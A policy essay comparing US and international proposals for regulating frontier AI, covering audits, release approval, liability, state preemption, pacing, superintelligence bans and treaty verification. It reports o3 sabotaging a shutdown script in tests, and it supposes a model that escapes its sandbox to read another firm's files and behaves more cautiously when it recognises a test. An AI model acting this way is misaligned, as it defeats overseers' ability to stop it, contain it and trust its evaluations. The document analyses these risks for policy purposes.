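They call these demands a minimum and say that whistleblower protection and safety rules for children's chatbots, among other measures left out of it, also deserve attention. The letter doesn't explicitly propose a power to block a release, although an enforceable standard implies some way of stopping a model that fails to meet it. The signatories ARI listed extend well beyond AI safety groups, to Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE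 Act, signed as an individual.

SB 53 meets neither the first demand nor the second. The state can punish a company for ignoring its own framework but cannot write that framework, and the law does not require an outside evaluation.

### Audits

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, which ARI calls compliance assurance, or whether those promises were good enough, which it calls adequacy assurance. A company that promised very little could pass a compliance audit every year.

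The Great American AI Act draft would require any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to hire a private auditor to check both compliance and adequacy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, would license the auditors and receive their reports. The FRONTIER Act sets different thresholds for the two checks. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessments of adequacy.

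In those assessments, the auditor would judge whether a company's protections ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A private firm would therefore have to make the calculation on which Bostrom, Jones and Häggström disagree, and its answer would depend heavily on how much weight it gave to delayed cures and future generations. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by setting a standard based on what a model can do and which protections it must have.

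Anthropic (2026) proposes that evaluators should see the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and be able to ask it questions. They would then state in a published review whether they agreed with the company's estimate of the risk. They would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise criticise the company freely.

ARI wants government examiners to examine AI companies first, because it sees no healthy market for private auditors yet. One team would test a company's models. Another, based on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, would inspect how the company manages safety. Private auditors could join once an official had certified that enough competent ones existed. Each company would first choose one to work alongside the government's examiners, and the government would later assign it a second private auditor. The government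 would permanently keep some examinations for itself, and it alone would judge adequacy.

ARI would also require companies to report confidentially each quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and to disclose any major change within four business days. These requirements are meant to help the regulator notice if models start improving faster than it can revise its standards.

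### The power to stop a model

The US government has already stopped some models without a clear statute saying when it may. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says Anthropic cut off all its users to avoid any risk of violating the restriction. Yet that same month Trump signed an executive order making federal reviews of new models voluntary, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

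The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, after a preliminary finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

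ARI's emergency orders would also take effect at once, but would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

These emergency measures let a company release its model unless someone steps in, whereas a release-approval law would bar release until the model had been approved. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed this approach in October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the safety standards, and a company could release a covered model only after an independent audit had confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Testing would continue after release. At an earlier hearing,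 she said that federal agencies, including the National Laboratories and experts in cyber and biological defence, must lead testing, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her framework is a list of principles for future legislation, so it is hard to compare with a bill clause by clause.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei also uses an approval system as his model. He compares frontier AI to aircraft and says regulators should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. An outside evaluator would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He says Anthropic first supported disclosure laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and badly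 designed rules could have created paperwork without addressing the real danger. He changed his mind mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

The legislative proposal Anthropic published with the essay is more tentative. Anthropic presents the power to block as a set of options and says policymakers could start with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding that a model "as deployed" poses a significant catastrophic risk. A further safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. Under this option, the agency could be dealing with a model already in use, whereas aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers.

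| Proposal | Who it covers | Who checks | How a model could be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Licensed private auditors | A court injunction after a violation |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers of models over 10²⁵ operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Several options, including agency or court orders |
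| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Licensed private auditors | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
| ARI's blueprint, August 2026 | Developers of models of at least 10²⁶ operations that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | Government examiners, perhaps later private auditors too | An emergency order that a court must extend |
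| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Government and independent experts | No release until an audit confirms compliance |

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, an older Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Department would do the testing and that a company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill bans deployment by companies that refuse to take part, but a company that took part could still release a model that the tests found dangerous.

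### Liability

Liability law applies after harm has happened. In the United States, someone injured by an AI system can already sue for negligence, but generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The duty of care in the September Senate draft would put a similar standard into federal law.

State bills have moved the other way since the controversy over California's vetoed SB 1047, putting more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). People can still bring ordinary negligence claims, and both House proposals would preserve them. Anthropic says that complying with a federal safety law should not protect a company from being sued under state law.

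New product liability rules in the European Union will apply to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. A person claiming for injury or property damage will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Liability can deter companies without requiring regulators to predict what will go wrong. Like Aguirre's plan for agents, however, it is weakest against the largest catastrophes.

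### One model under three laws

Suppose a company called Northgate has revenue of $8 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI development in three years. It trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In Northgate's tests, the model helps beginners with two of the five hard steps in making a pathogen, but the company's framework requires extra protections only once a model helps with four. During internal testing, a group of agents breaks out of the sandbox and reads files on another company's server before engineers shut them down. Northgate has not noticed that the model behaves more cautiously whenever it recognises a test.

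Under a transparency law like SB 53, Northgate publishes its framework and a summary of its risk assessments, then releases the model. Outside scientists can object that the four-step limit is too lax, but the state cannot change it or penalize Northgate for setting it. Northgate may not have to report the breakout, because nobody was hurt. If it had skipped a test it promised to run and someone found out, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, a little over an hour's revenue.

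An audit law like the FRONTIER Act would do better. The breakout would count as a loss of control, so Northgate would have to report it. A compliance audit would find nothing wrong, since Northgate followed its framework. But the company is big enough to also need an adequacy assessment, and the auditor doing it might well reject the four-step limit. An auditor with access to internal records might also notice that the model acts differently in tests. However, nothing in the bill's summary makes release depend on a favourable assessment. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, but a limit that was merely too lax might not count as such a risk.

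A release-approval law like Cantwell's would hold the model back if the federal standard required protections at two steps. It is the only one of the three that would make Northgate fix the problem before customers got the model. But if the auditors' tests were as recognisable as Northgate's, the model would pass and go on sale with official approval, which might make customers and other regulators less careful. The breakout also happened before Northgate asked to release anything. If the company kept the model for its own research, a law that applied only at release would not cover it. That is why the coalition's demand for evaluations before internal use matters, and why ARI counts internal use as deployment.

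### Who would control the rules?

Critics of regulation warn of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, so the concern is reasonable.

The thresholds in these proposals weaken the charge that big companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending, so its burdens would fall on Anthropic and a few equally rich competitors.

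A more serious worry is that companies will get weak supervision and use it to displace stronger laws. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls for a national framework built on the state laws and a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI specified preemption, the overriding of state laws, far more fully than the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption first, states could lose their laws before the federal replacement worked.

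Auditors can also become too close to the industry they audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Developers would likewise choose and pay their auditors under the House proposals. The June draft would also have protected auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, removing one reason to be careful. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors are still independent of the industry.

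Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", where a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and the industry could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on one customer. ARI's plan to begin with government examiners protects better against commercial pressure, but it requires the government to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more.

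Government examiners are also open to political pressure. Amodei wants protections against favouritism, and by August ARI was complaining that the Trump administration regularly blocked releases without specifying its criteria. An official with that much discretion could punish a company for its politics or approve a friend's dangerous model. Published standards and quick access to a court would reduce both dangers.

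### State rules and small developers

Opponents of state regulation say that companies cannot comply with 50 different sets of rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that one or two large states could set policy for everyone, since companies would have to follow the strictest rules nationwide. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell from the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' differing rules.

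Thierer's count covers AI bills of every kind, and only a few deal with catastrophic risk. The state laws on that subject are fairly similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A company could write one framework for California and reuse most of it in New York, though it would still have to meet different reporting deadlines.

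The patchwork argument is stronger when it concerns future state laws, which might conflict. But the freedom to pass those laws also lets states act when Congress does not. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden, for three years, every state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this would have included a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. Carson called the draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labour groups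 also had objections.

The narrower FRONTIER Act would override state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but spare general laws, protections for children and rules on how people use AI. It would still displace the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it falls short of the coalition's third demand. Anthropic would allow preemption only where the federal law is at least as strong as its own strongest proposals. ARI would let a company satisfy an equal or weaker state rule by complying with federal law, while states remained free to demand more. ARI's approach would remove duplicated paperwork without limiting the states, and it is the best answer to the patchwork objection unless one thinks strict state rules are themselves the problem.

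These laws would burden small developers less than their opponents suggest. Only the largest training runs reach 10²⁶ operations, and none of the laws normally covers a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model. The thresholds could even be too lenient. A laboratory with no sales could spend $3 billion on a frontier model and still avoid the main duties in SB 53, which depend on revenue, and the audits in the FRONTIER Act, which apply only to developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. ARI's and Anthropic's proposals would cover that laboratory because high spending alone is enough.

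Compute thresholds also go out of date, because a dangerous model may need fewer operations as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt companies as computing became cheaper but could not cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, rather than individual models, much as governments already regulate banks and insurers.

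Even for large companies, a fixed list of duties can waste effort. Amodei says Anthropic has found that minor requirements in its own voluntary rules can take up 95% of the compliance work, while the rules omit some of the biggest risks. Amending a statute can take years, so most of these proposals let a regulator update at least some of the requirements.

### Can evaluations support a decision to release?

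Approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Anthropic acknowledges that frontier AI evaluation is young and that there is not yet a mature field of independent evaluators. It would still require companies to engage an outside evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would also judge whether the company had cut anything important from the public version of its risk report. Anthropic thinks someone who reads only the public version should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the risk as someone who has seen everything.

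ARI would not rely on model tests alone. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and its developer did nothing, and inspections can show that a company never ran the tests. But a company can run every test it promised and still miss a danger that none of them measures.

Testing alone can't easily rule out rare failures. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without failing, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if it carries out 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. Most failures would be harmless, but a few might not be. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as in use.

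Current evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Some tests can measure whether a model finds serious flaws in software or helps a beginner with laboratory work, and if it does, the result can justify stronger protections or a delay. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have held back.

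When tests can't show whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must show that a model is an imminent danger, so in doubtful cases the company could go ahead. Under Cantwell's framework, an audit must first confirm that the model meets the standards, so a doubtful model might have to wait. ARI goes further and wants the company to halt further development or deployment if there is a dispute over whether a protection is adequate, until the dispute is resolved. With today's tests, that could take a long time and would amount to a pause for the company.

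## When should development stop, and could a stop be enforced?

Some campaigners want governments to forbid or slow the most dangerous kinds of AI and leave the rest alone, so that a pause does not depend on a disputed test result. The best-known demand of this sort is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

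This conditional prohibition covers only superintelligence, so mammography software and AlphaFold would stay legal. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reproduces the statement's introduction, which opens with the hope that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then lists dangers ranging from lost jobs to extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* later adopted the same two conditions.

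### Who would lift the ban?

The organisers wrote one sentence to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A law based on it would have to name a body to certify that each condition had been met.

For scientific consensus, the obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but its job is to summarise evidence rather than grant permission. Its members would have to reach agreement from theory and from weaker systems, because researchers can't test a superintelligence directly until somebody has built one, which the ban forbids. A signatory could reply that engineers work out whether a bridge will stand before they build it, and that the ban should stay if nobody can do the same for superintelligence.

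The choice of experts could decide the result. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best but have money at stake. A rule requiring near-unanimity would also give a few dissenters a veto.

Public support is easier to measure but no easier to define. The institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the statement's position, against 5% for the status quo, but that is support for imposing a ban, not lifting one. A government that wanted to lift a ban could cite a new poll, a vote in the legislature or a referendum, and each might give a different answer. None of them would include people in other countries, the same difficulty Häggström faced when he asked for the world's consent.

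### Defining superintelligence in law

The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". As a legal test, this definition would apply too late, because a regulator could confirm that a system met it only after the system existed. A developer could also stay within the law by pointing to a few tasks that people still did better.

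Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas set a much lower bar in a bill they unveiled in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The definition doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert. If it means an average person, general models on sale in late 2026 arguably meet it already, and the ban would cover products that hundreds of millions of people use.

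Legislators could forbid particular abilities, or limit something that developers need and inspectors can count, such as computing power, instead of banning superintelligence by name. Either rule would be easier to check, though it would also restrict some AI that is far from superintelligent.

### Off-switches, self-replication and red lines

The Sanders and Casar bill would also outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Subverting shutdown is one of the few abilities that researchers can test fairly directly. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it worked through a set of problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs.

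A working off-switch is also of limited use once a model has spread, because a company can shut down its own data centre but not a copy running on someone else's computers. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down only the copies of a model under their control. Campaigners therefore pair off-switches with a ban on self-replication, so that a model must not be able to copy itself to new machines without permission. Neither rule helps much with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users make the copies.

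A ban on autonomous self-improvement is harder to write, since companies already use AI for much of the work of building AI.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters, covers several of these limits. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of lines to governments, but the organisers' examples include handing AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that people cannot switch off.

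A government can keep a promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons by deciding to, because the promise restricts the government's own actions. A ban on self-replication is harder to keep because it restricts what a model is able to do, and developers may not know that until they have trained it. Governments could probably agree sooner on rules for their own actions, but those rules would do less to prevent a loss of control. In early December 2026, with the deadline a few weeks away, the main result of that autumn's diplomacy between the United States and China was far more modest, a planned hotline for reporting AI incidents.

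### Pacing

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development by coordinated agreement, without necessarily stopping it. In 2026 the idea moved from campaigners to the companies. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

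"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). SmarterX, an AI education company, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the signatories.

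In an open letter, employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary, and were not yet asking for one. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, expecting that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz). The think tank IFP finds three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone could accept the third claim while doubting the first, because the option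 is worth having even if nobody needs it soon.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) wanted to use the brake, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This step needs government support because some agreements between competitors would raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

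He thinks the pause campaigners requested in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying AI's dangers on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This affects the break-even calculation, in which a delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to make AI safer.

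Some critics of the essay distrusted its source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay made a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader. That is a reason for governments to set the pace, which Anthropic also says it wants, but it does not reduce the danger.

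On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include testing, audits, evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years for routine work such as filtering data, but says a model that built its own successor without human understanding would be entirely different. To separate the two, he suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

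The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would produce a median delay of about two months before AI can do all AI research, and of three and a half to five months before it can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's own commitments would gain less time. A 14-day waiting period, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, and postponing a training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that a rule that sounds strict can have little effect. A two-month delay would also do little harm. If advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points would offset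 the lives lost to the delay.

Amodei thinks that careful work can make the risks very small, and that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Lifland expects it to take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. Amodei and Lifland favor different policies largely because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. A speed limit may be enough if the remaining problems need a year or two of good engineering, but if they need decades, it would only postpone the catastrophe by a few months.

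### The bills in Congress

Sanders's first step, in March 2026, was to propose a moratorium on AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The draft text from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The bill would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law to stop companies from releasing harmful products, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a forum post. It would also bar exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against the same dangers, to keep companies from building abroad instead.

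This rule is easy to enforce, since nobody can hide a construction site the size of several football pitches. But it is only loosely connected to the danger. Companies could keep training more capable models in their existing data centres, while a hospital group that wanted a new one for reading scans would have to wait.

The September bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to the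 Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. A permanent ban is stricter than what the statement's signatories asked for, because lifting it would require a new law, whatever the evidence or public support.

Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing a Republican Congress. The White House chose a voluntary accord instead, which Trump presented to technology executives on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did recommend embedded evaluators like those Amodei had proposed.

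### How inspectors could check an agreement

A country that slows down alone may only fall behind, so most of these proposals eventually need a treaty. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace*, the engineering firm Amodo explains that verification technology would let the two countries limit AI without trusting each other, as it did for nuclear weapons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, from November 2025, is among the most detailed plans. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also forbid using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, and roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

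Verification would begin with the chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines those factories need, so monitors could count new chips as they left the factory. The millions of chips that already exist are harder to find. Under the draft, anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. The largest cluster allowed without registration, running at 40% of its top speed, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

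Inspectors would then have to check that registered chips had not been moved. A chip can answer a signal from a trusted server, and because no signal travels faster than light, its reply time limits how far away it can be. To stop smuggling, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund has asked the government to require location verification for advanced chips. A treaty body could use the same technology.

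Inspectors would then visit each data centre to compare its chips with the register, and governments would look for secret sites using satellites and electricity records. How easily they could find those sites depends on the limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s and some 40 megawatts of power, which is hard to conceal. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time would need about 290 H100s and less than half a megawatt, and could fit in a corner of an office building. A low limit gives a wider margin of safety but makes cheating much harder to detect from outside, so enforcement would rely more on the chip register.

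Even in a declared data centre, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less, so inspectors could measure or restrict the traffic between chips. They could also ask the owner to keep records of a training run, then repeat random parts of it to check that the results match. Neither method is ready for use between rivals who want to protect military and commercial secrets. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because in much of today's training a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, which looks a lot like answering users' questions.

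Some cheating would leave no trace in the hardware, so the draft also provides for short-notice inspections, and governments would rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

If a country did cheat, the others would have to respond, which could also be dangerous. The CAIS Action Fund based its proposals on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that rival powers can deter each other without a treaty because each could sabotage the other's attempt to build a dominant AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. This deterrence requires less trust than a treaty but just as much information. A government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project might start a war, so inspections would be useful even to countries that agreed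 to no limits.

### Would China join?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if democracies stopped development, authoritarian countries would continue, and that he could not see how to persuade them to stop. By September he was proposing to try to persuade them.

The evidence on Chinese intentions is mixed. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027, so the country seems unlikely to give up AI. But the plan is to spread useful applications, and most of it could go ahead under a ban on superintelligence. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025 a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee included preventing a loss of control among its principles. During Xi's state visit to Washington a year later, the two governments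 took the first steps towards their hotline.

Before that meeting, the Center for American Progress argued that recent incidents with rogue AI had created an opening for talks on loss of control. It did not expect a treaty but thought not trying would be more foolish. IFP wants the two countries to use their dialogue to prepare verification measures. This doesn't commit China to limiting any training run, but it is a reason not to treat a Chinese refusal as certain before anyone has made an offer.

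China has as much reason to doubt the United States, whose president wants to win the race. Company leaders have also made their support conditional on others stopping. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If each party will stop only if the others do, a reliable way to check that they have stopped could change what they decide. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) imagines a verifiable agreement between the two countries after a "warning shot", an AI disaster too small to end civilisation but big enough to frighten both governments.

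A low cap would also bring both countries down to the same level, which should appeal to the one that is behind and trouble the one that is ahead. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while American export controls continue to deny it advanced chips, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that chip tracking was another way to hold them back.

If China refused, the United States could still slow down for a while. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. Anthropic says that chips are the most important ingredient in AI and that export controls have been very successful in limiting China's supply. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supports three bills on chips, one of which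 would require location checks on exports. Lifland replies that the lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires. The two positions are partly compatible, since the lead can cover a slowdown of a few months. The objection about China is weak against a slowdown that short, though it is strong against an indefinite ban by one country.

### Would better algorithms defeat a limit on computing power?

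Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. With their uncertainty range of five to 14 months per halving, the same reduction would take roughly three to eight years. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten that time.

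The treaty's drafters accept part of this objection. In November 2025 they believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. Companies have since trained much more capable models. A ban on new training runs would not remove those models, and people could use them to look for better algorithms.

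One reply is that a cap would slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need large experiments to discover which ideas work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, which implies slower progress for anyone confined to small training runs. A treaty body could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but prohibited training runs might then be small enough to hide in ordinary offices.

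The other reply is to restrict the research. The draft treaty would prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This closes the gap in principle, but ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres. A researcher can test a new method on a few chips, and an American law against publishing one would face a challenge under the First Amendment. Limits on computing power could probably hold for some years, which would be useful if safety research made good progress in that time, but they could not support a permanent ban by themselves.

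### What each proposal would also block

| Proposal | What it would stop | Beneficial uses it would also block |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until both conditions hold | Any cure or discovery that only superintelligence could provide, while the ban lasts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI until rules exist | The same discoveries permanently, new general models for science during the pause, and possibly some current ones |
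| Data-centre moratorium | New and upgraded AI data centres | Extra computing power for medicine, weather forecasting and power grids |
| Red lines | Particular uses and abilities | Few, mainly some automated security work |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Using a much better model to build its successors | Almost none at first, though later models and their benefits would arrive some months late |
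| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Most new general models, and the largest specialised ones unless exempt |

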